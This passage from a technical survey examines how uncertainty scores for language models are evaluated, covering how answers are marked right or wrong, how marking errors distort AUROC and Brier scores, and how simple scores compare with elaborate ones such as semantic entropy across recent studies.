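Choosing a map still requires a judgment about what a score should do. Suppose a model is often wrong when its samples agree completely, because it repeats misconceptions, and more often right when they vary a little. A monotone map has to give both groups the same confidence. A map that fits each bin freely could separate them, but only by assigning lower confidence to answers with lower uncertainty. Huang and colleagues used a map of this kind on semantic entropy for GPT-3.5 and reduced its RCE on SQuAD from 0.100 to 0.037. This improves the forecasts, but it would be odd to credit semantic entropy for the improvement, since it had ranked those answers in the wrong order.

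For scores that are already confidences, researchers can compute the Brier score before and after recalibration. The first result applies to a user who sees the model's own number, and the second to a developer who can fit a recalibration map first. In the tests by Seifi and colleagues, the confidences that models stated in words had an ECE of 0.29 before recalibration. Of the stated confidences that the software could read, 80.7 per cent were the maximum value. A map can replace that maximum with a more realistic value, but it has to give all those answers the same confidence, whether they are right or wrong.

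## How much does the result depend on how answers are marked right or wrong?

AUROC, the Brier score and recalibration all need answers marked right or wrong, and software usually marks free-text answers. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 relied on automatic marks. Only 14 of those 61 checked the marks against human judgments. Changing the marking method can reverse which of two uncertainty scores performs better, even when the model, its answers and the uncertainty scores stay the same.

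### Four ways to mark an answer

The simplest correctness functions count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the answer, all counted in words. Most papers use F1, the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", recall is 1, precision is 1/6 and F1 is 0.29.

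AUROC needs each answer marked right or wrong, so researchers choose a threshold for F1. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of $n$ words that includes it has an F1 of $2/(n+1)$. A threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts correct answers of up to three words, 0.3 accepts up to five, and 0.1 up to about nineteen. Later papers report different thresholds for Kuhn and colleagues' test of semantic entropy. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists 0.5, while McCabe and colleagues give 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It must be Paris" has an F1 of 0.4, so it is marked wrong at 0.5 but right at 0.3.

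Two related measures are ROUGE-2, which compares runs of two words, and BLEU, which compares runs of up to four. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues describe a serious flaw in how researchers apply them. The standard software returns a ROUGE-2 score of zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and a BLEU score of zero if either has fewer than four. Most references in the question sets they examined have only one or two words, so even a perfect answer can get zero.

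Embedding measures such as BERTScore and SentenceBERT compare numerical representations of the two texts instead of their words. They can detect paraphrases, but they also need a threshold for marking an answer right or wrong.

A judging model reads the question, the reference answer and the answer being marked, and decides whether that answer is correct. Some judges reply yes or no, while others give a rating, such as the number from 0 to 100 that McCabe and colleagues asked for. AlignScore is a smaller model trained to rate whether two texts agree. Judges handle paraphrases better, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that they have biases of their own.

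Exact checks need neither a reference text nor a threshold, but few factual questions allow them. They are possible for code, since a program either passes its tests or fails them, and for writing tasks where software can verify whether a sentence meets a stated constraint.

### Agreement with human markers

Santilli and colleagues tested seven correctness functions, some at several thresholds, on eight uncertainty scores, four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked the models to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence". Four people each marked the same 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, with 150 answers from each of three question sets.

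The table shows how well each function agreed with the four human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Each range covers the four markers.

| Correctness function | Threshold | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L, F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
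| SentenceBERT | 0.9 | 0 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| ROUGE-L, recall only | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Judging model (Qwen2.5-72B) | none | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | none | 0.83–0.86 |

Labels from the judging model and AlignScore agreed with human labels about as well as human labels agreed with each other. ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5 marked almost every answer wrong, because a full sentence rarely reaches an F1 of 0.5 against a reference of a few words. No single threshold fixes this. On TriviaQA, labels from a threshold of 0.1 agreed with human labels far better than those from 0.3 (0.41 to 0.47 against 0.07 to 0.09), but on SimpleQA, 0.3 was far better (0.38 to 0.48 against 0.10 to 0.13).

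These results don't show that ROUGE-L failed in earlier studies where the models gave short answers. In a small human check, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found ROUGE-L, AlignScore and a judging model all adequate for short answers, but long answers were much harder to mark. The check used only 50 pairs of answers per question set, and one of the researchers did the marking.

### Random mistakes pull AUROC towards one half

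Suppose first that marking mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, once we know whether an answer is really right. Let $A$ be the true AUROC. Let $a$ be the share of truly right answers among those marked right, and $b$ the share of truly right answers among those marked wrong. To compute the measured AUROC, we draw one answer marked right and one marked wrong. There are three possibilities:

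- The marks are correct for both, with probability $a(1-b)$. The answer marked wrong then has the higher uncertainty with probability $A$.
- The marks are mistaken for both, with probability $(1-a)b$. The answer marked wrong then has the higher uncertainty with probability $1-A$.
- Both answers are really right or both are really wrong, with probability $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. The score then puts either one higher with probability one half.

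Adding these up and simplifying gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a-b)(A-0.5).$$

Santilli and colleagues derive the same result in a longer form, and *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent formula for training classifiers on corrupted labels.

Every score's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, $a-b$, so the order of the scores is unchanged on average as long as $a$ is larger than $b$. The values are still biased towards 0.5, so when Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in this case, their description is true only of the order.

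Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula, $A(1-2p)+p$, for marks that are each flipped with probability $p$. It holds when right and wrong answers are equally common, because then $a = 1-p$ and $b = p$. With a true AUROC of 0.80 and $p = 0.1$, the measured value is

$$0.80 \times 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74.$$

The loss is larger for a model that is usually right. If 90 per cent of its answers are right and $p$ is still 0.1, half of the answers marked wrong are actually right, so $b = 0.5$. Since $a = 0.99$, the measured AUROC is only 0.65. A difference of 0.04 between two scores shrinks to 0.02, which is harder to detect in a small test.

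Good judging models make fewer mistakes than this. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a person disagreed with the judging model on fewer than 6 of 100 answers. But if a language model is right 94 per cent of the time, as several were on SQuAD in Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, even a 5 per cent error rate in judging would lower an uncertainty metric's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.66.

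If people mark a random sample of the answers, researchers can estimate $a$ and $b$ and undo the shrinkage. With $a-b = 0.8$, a measured 0.74 becomes $0.5 + 0.24/0.8 = 0.80$. This works only if the marking mistakes are unrelated to the score.

### Mistakes that depend on length

Marking mistakes often do depend on something that also affects the score. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each are right. A word-overlap measure marks the short answers correctly but marks all the long ones wrong. We compare two uncertainty scores:

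- Length: long answers count as uncertain and short ones as certain. This score is unrelated to being right, so its true AUROC is 0.50.
- An informative score that ignores length: it is low for 80 per cent of right answers and high for 80 per cent of wrong ones. Its true AUROC is 0.80.

The overlap measure marks 25 answers right, all of them short, and 75 wrong, of which 50 are long. Length ranks the answer marked wrong higher in two thirds of the right-wrong pairs and ties in the rest, so its measured AUROC is 0.83. The marking errors are random with respect to the informative score. All the answers marked right are right, and so are a third of those marked wrong, so the formula gives $0.5 + \tfrac23 \times 0.3 = 0.70$. Length, which is worthless as an uncertainty score, now has a higher measured AUROC than the informative score, and testing more answers won't change that.

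Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Uncertainty scores based on the probability of the whole answer are higher for long answers, and F1 is lower for them because precision falls. The next table gives rank correlations between a model's confidence (low uncertainty) and three other quantities. The probes are classifiers on hidden states, trained on different marks.

| Source of confidence | Answer length | Marked right by ROUGE-L (F1 threshold 0.1) | Marked right by judging model |
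|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L marks | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on the judge's marks | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Sequence probability ranks first under ROUGE-L but joint last under the judge, while perplexity rises from last to second. Perplexity does badly under ROUGE-L because long answers tend to have slightly lower perplexity, so the model appears confident about answers that ROUGE-L marks wrong. With a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5, perplexity's correlation is −0.3, which is worse than guessing.

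The probe trained on the judge's marks has an unfair advantage when the same judge grades it, but it also comes first of the four under AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall, neither of which depends much on answer length. Answer length alone is competitive under the overlap and embedding measures but comes last under the judging models.

The 2024 workshop paper *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics* had already traced a conflict between two earlier studies to how they marked answers. One used word overlap and the other used a judging model.

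Length is probably not the only factor that affects both the uncertainty score and the marking. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could raise a model's uncertainty while also lowering the overlap with the reference. A judging model and an uncertainty score may also share errors, particularly if the same model produces both the judgements and the score. ROUGE-L recall doesn't penalise length, but it can wrongly give a high score to an answer that lists several candidates, such as "Paris, Lyon or Marseille".

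### How much a convenient choice can gain

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could raise an uncertainty score's ranking just by choosing the correctness function. As a reference, they averaged results over several judging models and recorded how often each of 14 scores ranked in the top three across their question-answering tests. They then chose the correctness function and its settings to favour one score at a time.

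| Uncertainty score | Top three, reference | Top three, favourable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token log-probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.000 | 0.188 |
| SAR, token version | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Minimum token log-probability, which uses only the least likely token in the answer, went from rarely reaching the top three to reaching it half the time. G-NLL, the score from greedy decoding that three of the four researchers had proposed, reached the top three nearly twice as often. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has chosen a correctness function in bad faith, and a researcher who picks one out of habit could benefit just as much without knowing it.

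### Human and automatic marks compared

Ilia and Aziz compared seven uncertainty scores using human marks and automatic marks from correctness functions. They tested four small models on 300 factual questions, which gave twelve combinations of model and question set with 100 answers each. They called a correctness function good if its F1 against the human marks was above 0.7, and bad if it was below 0.3.

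The score that ranked first under human marks mostly stayed near the top under the good functions, with an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 in all twelve combinations. Its AUROC often fell, though. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the confidence the model stated in words had an AUROC of 0.92 under human marks and 0.81 on average under the good functions, while the worst score's AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.62. Ilia and Aziz conclude that marking errors harm the most informative scores most. Random errors alone would produce much of this pattern, because they pull AUROC toward 0.5 and so lower the highest values most. Picking the best score from only 100 answers also tends to overstate its performance under the marks used to pick it.

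For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, predictive entropy ranked last under human marks, with an AUROC of 0.67. Under the bad functions it averaged 0.96 and usually ranked first, while the score that had been best dropped to sixth or seventh. Random marking errors can't explain this increase, because they only pull AUROC towards 0.5. It means that the same thing was influencing both the marks and predictive entropy.

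A marking function that agrees closely with people may still give an unreliable ranking of uncertainty scores. Ilia and Aziz found that functions with an F1 of about 0.8 to 0.9 varied considerably in how closely they reproduced the human ranking of the scores. F1 doesn't measure whether a function's mistakes fall on answers with high or low confidence under a particular score.

### Several judges, exact checks and Elo ratings

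Ielanskyi and colleagues propose marking the answers with several judging models and prompts, computing an AUROC from each set of marks, and averaging the AUROCs. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a score's AUROC reached 0.04, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Marking the answers for all their experiments cost roughly \$40.

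The standard deviation halved because the calculation drew judges at random from a pool, and averaging four independent draws always halves it. This standard deviation reflects how much the judges in the pool differ, but not any bias they all share. Averaging AUROCs also doesn't undo the shrinkage towards 0.5. If three judges each make random mistakes on 10 per cent of a balanced set, a true AUROC of 0.80 still averages 0.74. Taking a majority vote on each answer first would cut the error rate to 2.8 per cent and give 0.78, but only if the judges' mistakes were independent.

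A faulty reference answer often misleads all the judges. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked at the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. The reference answer to "Kodkod, margay, oncilla and caracal are all types of what?" was "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "wild cat". For a question about the actor Donald Sutherland, the accepted answers were names for the Scottish district of Sutherland. Disagreement between judges is therefore useful for finding questions to remove.

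Exact checks don't need reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues used them on programming problems with tests and on writing tasks with constraints that software can verify. On the writing tasks, most of the approximate correctness functions did not rank the uncertainty scores the way the exact check did. Only the largest judging models came close, and only with an adapted prompt. A correct text could have a completely different meaning from the reference, so judging models that checked for a match made errors. Exact checks cover different tasks, however, and a score that predicts failing code may not predict false statements about history.

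To combine results from many tests, Ielanskyi and colleagues borrow Elo ratings from chess. Each combination of model and task is a game between two uncertainty scores, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. All scores start with 1,000 points. If two scores have $R_A$ and $R_B$ points, the expected result for the first is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After each game, competitor A's rating changes by $2(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $E_A$ is A's expected score. The procedure covers 100,000 randomly drawn games. A competitor with a 400-point lead has odds of about ten to one of winning the next game.

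The method works even when researchers have tested different scores on different tasks, which is hard to handle with average ranks. But it ignores margins, so a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1. It also can't correct biased marks. In the example with short and long answers, length would win every comparison where answers are marked by word overlap.

### Proper scoring rules grade the mark, not the truth

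Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts of the outcome, which in these tests is whether an answer is marked right or wrong. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) defines labels as corrupted when their probability for a given input differs from the true label's. If the marks are corrupted in this way, a strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to a forecast that matches the probability of the corrupted label.

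If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the marker flips each mark with probability $p$, the chance that it is marked right is

$$\tilde q = q(1-p) + (1-q)p.$$

If an answer has probability $q = 0.9$ of being correct and each mark is wrong at random with probability $p = 0.1$, the answer is marked correct with probability $q(1-p) + (1-q)p = 0.82$. A model that reports the true probability, 0.9, will look overconfident and have a worse expected Brier score than one that reports 0.82. If we know the error rate, we can at least correct for random mistakes by solving this equation for $q$, which recovers 0.9.

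Marking mistakes that depend on answer length can reverse the ranking of the two uncertainty scores under the Brier score, just as they do under AUROC. The table uses the same 100 short and long answers as before. For each set of marks, we recalibrate both uncertainty scores on a large sample marked the same way.

| Score | AUROC, true marks | AUROC, overlap marks | Brier, true marks | Brier, overlap marks |
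|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Informative score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.160 | 0.165 |

With true marks, recalibration correctly turns length into a constant forecast of 0.5. With overlap marks, it assigns 0.5 to short answers and 0 to long ones. These forecasts predict the overlap marks very well, so they get a good Brier score. But a user who relied on them would discard every long answer, although half of them are right.

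## Do elaborate scores beat simple ones?

An uncertainty score can be elaborate because it uses a complicated formula or because it needs many answers to the same question. Recent comparisons offer little evidence that complicated formulas help, except those trained on answers graded as right or wrong. Generating extra answers is more often worth the computation, especially when the model writes at length before reaching a conclusion that software can compare. On short factual questions, scores based on ten answers are often barely better at ranking errors than scores based on one.

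### Short factual questions

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tests six scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD (without its passages). It reports AUROC once with answers graded by ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3, and once with answers graded by GPT-4o-mini.

Which score ranks first depends on how answers are marked. Under ROUGE, which tends to mark long answers wrong, EigenScore averages 0.763 for Llama and 0.817 for Mistral, ahead of semantic entropy at 0.751 and 0.782. Under the judge, EigenScore falls to 0.686 and 0.656, and semantic entropy is the best of the six scores for both models, at 0.760 and 0.712.

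The paper's abstract mentions drops of up to 45.9 per cent. The largest is for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The abstract's percentage divides this 27-point loss by the lower number; divided by the original value, the loss is 31 per cent. But an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and measured from there, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage. Most of the large drops occurred with Mistral. With Llama, the averages for perplexity and semantic entropy rose by about 0.01 under the judge.

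Which score does better also depends on the prompt. Without examples in the prompt, semantic entropy beat perplexity by 0.035 for Llama and 0.142 for Mistral. With five examples of the expected answer format, perplexity scored slightly higher than semantic entropy for Llama (0.784 against 0.773) but still much lower for Mistral (0.635 against 0.732). The examples may help perplexity by showing the model whether to answer with a bare name or a full sentence, a choice that affects token probabilities but not meaning.

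Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL, computed from one greedy answer, with five kinds of entropy estimated from ten sampled answers. They tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on trivia, search queries and elementary mathematics. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the five entropies. The table breaks these averages down by type of answer and marking method.

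| Answers and marks | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Short phrases, judging model | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| Full sentences, judging model, pretrained models | 0.637 | 0.598 |
| Full sentences, judging model, instruction-tuned models | 0.597 | 0.613 |

G-NLL beat all five entropies in 13 of 18 settings. Three of its five losses were with the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, which is closer to the models people use than the pretrained versions are. The practical differences are small. When the most uncertain fifth of answers was withheld, 72.9 per cent of the rest were right with G-NLL and 71.8 per cent with discrete semantic entropy. Still, G-NLL needs only one answer and the entropies need ten samples, so matching them is a good result, particularly as Aichberger and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature for the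 entropies on held-out questions.

### Answer length as a baseline

Counting the tokens in an answer requires no probabilities, hidden states or extra samples. *The Illusion of Progress* tests this baseline with the judge's marks and with examples in the prompt. It also tests the average length of ten sampled answers and the standard deviation of their lengths.

| Score | Answers used | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
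|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 1 | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Average length | 10 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of length | 10 | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| EigenScore | 10 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, the length of one answer does as well as EigenScore and better than perplexity. But the paper's claim that length rivals or exceeds semantic entropy is too strong. Across the six combinations of model and question set, average length beat semantic entropy once, by 0.007, and tied once. On TriviaQA with Llama, average length lost by 0.133.

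EigenScore correlates with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so length accounts for most of its variation, and it may largely be detecting verbosity. Semantic entropy correlates less strongly with length, at 0.44 and 0.63.

Wrong answers were longer here even though a judge marked them, so length's success isn't just a product of marking by word overlap. One reason may be that the paper counts refusals as wrong, and a sentence saying that the model doesn't know is longer than a name or a date. A user can recognise a refusal without an uncertainty score. When Santilli and colleagues asked for single-sentence answers and used models as judges, length came last, so its strength as a baseline also depends on how much the prompt lets length vary.

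Length may also contribute to G-NLL's results. Dividing G-NLL by the number of tokens lowered its average AUROC on full sentences from 0.617 to 0.547, close to chance. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that averaging dilutes the few unlikely tokens that reveal an error. But the undivided sum also grows with length, and they did not include length alone in their comparison.

### Long answers with a short conclusion

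Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found a much larger advantage for sampling. They gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven clinical specialties. The models wrote an answer that included the letter of the chosen option, and software checked that letter against the answer key. For semantic entropy, Testoni and Calixto sampled ten answers and grouped them by letter, so they didn't need an entailment model. G-NLL used the probability of the whole written answer.

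Semantic entropy performed best overall and worked well for nearly all the models, including one with only 3 billion parameters. G-NLL did poorly on both AUROC and calibration. It did better with s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, where its AUROC was 0.773, compared with 0.861 for semantic entropy. With DeepSeek-R1-70B, another reasoning model, the AUROC was 0.686 for G-NLL and 0.837 for semantic entropy.

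Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on science and mathematics questions with a checkable option or number. They compared four confidence measures on the same long responses from instruction-tuned and reasoning models:

- Verbal confidence: most models kept repeating a few high values, whether or not they were right.
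- P(True): many models put nearly all the probability on "true".
- Claim-conditioned probability: this method uses an entailment model to check whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning, then multiplies the token confidences together. The product shrinks towards zero in long answers, as the probability of a whole answer does.
- Answer consistency: the share of ten sampled responses that reach the same conclusion. Only this measure was well calibrated across models and datasets.

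The most complicated of the four formulas failed, and the one that worked only counts matching answers. But the benchmark tests confidences without recalibrating them. Müller and colleagues point out that recalibration can't restore information a score has lost, but values merely squeezed together near 0 or 1 may still differ usefully.

The benchmark leaves out semantic entropy, perplexity and most of the graph scores, largely because these aren't confidences between 0 and 1. It therefore doesn't show that answer consistency beats them. Discrete semantic entropy uses the same group sizes as answer consistency, so the two would probably rank the questions similarly.

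### Does the order survive a change of metric?

For the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, Testoni and Calixto report AUROC, ECE and the Brier score together. They include a regression that predicts correctness from the number of tokens, questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the model's reasoning. Each cell lists the two models in that order.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
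|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 / 0.861 | 0.051 / 0.065 | 0.088 / 0.088 |
| Regression on reasoning features | 0.793 / 0.769 | 0.014 / 0.039 | 0.095 / 0.116 |
| G-NLL | 0.686 / 0.773 | 0.097 / 0.128 | 0.116 / 0.140 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.661 / 0.735 | 0.168 / 0.159 | 0.142 / 0.143 |

Semantic entropy ranks first under both AUROC and the Brier score, but the regression ranks first under ECE. For DeepSeek, AUROC and the Brier score produce the same full ranking. For s1.1, G-NLL is slightly better than the regression on AUROC but clearly worse on the Brier score.

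The regression had an advantage on ECE and the Brier score because Testoni and Calixto fitted it to marked answers, using 40 per cent of the data. They did not recalibrate the other scores, so those results depend partly on how the scores were scaled to between 0 and 1. Both models answered about 85 per cent of these questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 0.85 would have had a Brier score of about 0.13. G-NLL had a worse Brier score than this for s1.1, although its AUROC of 0.773 means that it did separate right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration would probably improve G-NLL's Brier score, and might make it better than the regression's.

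The regression has a low ECE, but for s1.1 its Brier score is only about a tenth below the constant forecast's 0.13, while semantic entropy's is about a third below.

When Seifi and colleagues recalibrated every score, the ranking by Brier score matched the ranking by AUROC. The two studies are limited evidence, but together they suggest that an AUROC ranking often carries over to the Brier score once every score has a fitted calibration map. They also suggest that the AUROC ranking is little help in predicting the ranking by ECE.

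Comparisons between models need more care. Testoni and Calixto average ECE and the Brier score into a single calibration figure, and report that Llama-3.2-3B has the best AUROC but some of the worst calibration. Part of this contrast arises because the models differ in accuracy. At a sampling temperature of 1, Llama-3.2-3B was right 42 per cent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.153, while Llama-3.3-70B was right 77 per cent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.112. Measured against each model's own base rate, their skill is almost the same, at 0.37 and 0.36. The smaller model has a larger ECE (0.101 against 0.036), but its better resolution offsets this.

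### Trained and combined scores

Training a score on marked answers can improve it more than refining its formula. Bakman and colleagues tested up to 19 scores on trivia and school mathematics with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers. They measured the scores by prediction rejection ratio (PRR), where 1 is a perfect ranking. Over the four combinations of model and question set, the best untrained score averaged 0.66. Including the two trained scores, LARS and SAPLMA, raised the best score's average to 0.74. The gain was largest for Llama on mathematics, from 0.59 to 0.72.

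LARS had an advantage because Bakman and colleagues trained it on 18,000 examples, including 8,000 from the same trivia set and 5,000 from the same mathematics set. Training on unrelated questions could help much less.

A linear combination of all the scores, each recalibrated first, brought the average to 0.77. A plain average of the untrained scores, each rescaled to have the same mean and spread, needs no graded answers. On trivia it beat the best untrained score by 0.06 for Llama and 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini, but on mathematics it did worse by 0.03 and 0.01. A developer also has to compute every score in the combination.

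Trained scores can be fragile when the questions change. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a given share of wrong answers on mathematics problems, then applied them to trivia. For GPT-4o-mini, the share caught by LARS, a trained score, missed the target by 0.289 on average, compared with 0.045 for semantic entropy and 0.049 for the average token log-probability. For Llama, the errors were 0.130, 0.073 and 0.103, in the same order. A small error on this test isn't enough to recommend a score, because random numbers would also catch about the same share of wrong answers on any set of questions.

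### Why the studies disagree

The next table compares the main results. The gap is the elaborate score's result minus the simple score's, and Bakman and colleagues' figures are averages over the four settings.

| Study and setting | Metric | Simpler option | More elaborate option | Gap | Proper score reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama | AUROC | Perplexity, 0.78 | Semantic entropy, 0.77 | −0.01 | No |
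| *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral | AUROC | Answer length, 0.69 | Semantic entropy, 0.73 | +0.04 | No |
| Aichberger and colleagues, 18 settings | AUROC | G-NLL, 0.72 | Discrete semantic entropy, 0.71 | −0.01 | No |
| Testoni and Calixto, DeepSeek | AUROC | G-NLL, 0.69 | Semantic entropy, 0.84 | +0.15 | Brier |
| Testoni and Calixto, s1.1 | AUROC | G-NLL, 0.77 | Semantic entropy, 0.86 | +0.09 | Brier |
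| Müller and colleagues | Calibration | Verbal confidence, poor | Answer consistency, good | No single figure | No |
| Bakman and colleagues | PRR | Best untrained score, 0.66 | Best trained score, 0.74 | +0.08 | No |
| Bakman and colleagues | PRR | Best single score, 0.74 | Linear combination, 0.77 | +0.03 | No |

The studies disagree most about G-NLL, which narrowly beat semantic entropy in one study and lost badly to it in another. Both studies used ten samples, so the number of samples doesn't explain the difference.

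Task and answer length explain more. If the answer is "Paris", its probability depends almost entirely on the fact in question. In a clinical explanation, most tokens concern phrasing, and G-NLL sums the negative log-probabilities of all of them. Semantic entropy was computed only from the option letter, which also avoided the errors of an entailment model. The clinical comparison therefore changed both the number of answers and the part of each answer that was scored. A more controlled test would have compared semantic entropy over the ten letters with the probability of the letter in a single answer.

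Testoni and Calixto also shuffled the options before each sample. A model that tends to pick whichever option comes first will then give different answers across samples, which raises semantic entropy. A single greedy answer can't show this variation, so some of semantic entropy's advantage may come from shuffling the options rather than from sampling.

The type of model also matters. Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning often makes a model put nearly all its probability on one option letter, so token probabilities provide little information about individual questions. Reasoning models varied by developer: DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more of the spread across options, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not. The instruction-tuning finding is consistent with G-NLL's losses with the large instruction-tuned Llama. But Mistral's models were an exception to the pattern, so it doesn't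 account for perplexity doing badly with an older Mistral model in *The Illusion of Progress*. These are observations of finished models, so they can't show which part of training is responsible.

### What extra answers buy

G-NLL adds almost no computation if the user receives the greedy answer, because the model has to generate one answer anyway. Sampling ten more answers produces about eleven times as much text in total. For a trivia question, that adds a few dozen tokens. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, responses in Müller and colleagues' benchmark averaged 2,403 tokens, so ten more would add about 24,000. Reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens, so ten more would add about 42,000.

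Using more computation to find a single answer doesn't seem to help much. Aichberger and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with beam search, which follows several promising answers at once and keeps the most likely one. With five beams, the resulting score had an average AUROC of 0.709, no better than G-NLL's 0.721, although the two averages are based on partly different answers.

For models that show their reasoning, the regression on reasoning features takes less compute than sampling because it needs only one response. Its Brier score came within 0.007 of semantic entropy's for DeepSeek, but the gap was 0.028 for s1.1. More occurrences of "Wait" lowered the predicted chance of a right answer for DeepSeek and raised it for s1.1, so a developer would have to refit the regression for each model.

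Comparing sampled answers also offers some protection against prompts that make a model sound confident. Bakman and colleagues added an instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation. For GPT-4o-mini, this damaged scores based on token probabilities the most, and scores that compare sampled answers less. Typing errors and earlier conversation made little difference to most scores of either kind.

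A different kind of repetition helps with long texts that make many separate claims. Bakman and colleagues split biographies and other long answers into claims, had the model write a question for each claim, and asked it that question afresh. If the new answer disagreed with the claim, the claim got the highest uncertainty. Otherwise it got the uncertainty score of the new answer. This generally ranked claims better than scoring them directly, and averaging over five questions per claim improved the results further in nearly every case. The scores still did noticeably worse on these claims than on short trivia questions.

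## What do proper scoring rules leave out?

Proper scoring rules measure how well stated probabilities predict marked outcomes. Several research groups argue that users need more than this, and some have proposed new metrics for what they think is missing. Researchers can often measure what is missing with a proper rule by applying it to a different outcome or a different set of questions.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

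A confidence estimator can get a good Brier score without taking the answer into account. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They gave each question a difficulty $d$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and made each answer right with probability $1-d$. An estimator that reports $1-d$ for all ten answers has a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.25 and 0.50 for one that always reports 0.5. But because it gives every answer to a question the same confidence, it can't help anyone choose between them.

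Xia and colleagues propose three metrics that don't need answers marked right or wrong:

- Robustness: change the wording of the instructions but not the question, and measure how much the confidence varies among prompts that produce equivalent answers. The metric is one minus the average standard deviation.
- Stability: sample several answers to one prompt, and compute the same quantity within the largest group of answers that share a meaning.
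- Sensitivity: take the average gap in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, and compare it with the average gap inside the largest group. The metric is the average absolute difference between the two.

If nine of ten answers share a meaning and each has a confidence of 0.8, while the tenth has 0.3, stability is 1 and sensitivity is 0.5. The estimator that uses only the question has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

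The researchers tested ten confidence methods on eleven models and four sets of factual questions. The table gives averages over the models for six of the methods on PopQA, one of the question sets. P(IK) is a probe that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers.

| Method | Brier | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | 0.16 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
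| SAPLMA, a probe on the answer | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(True) | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
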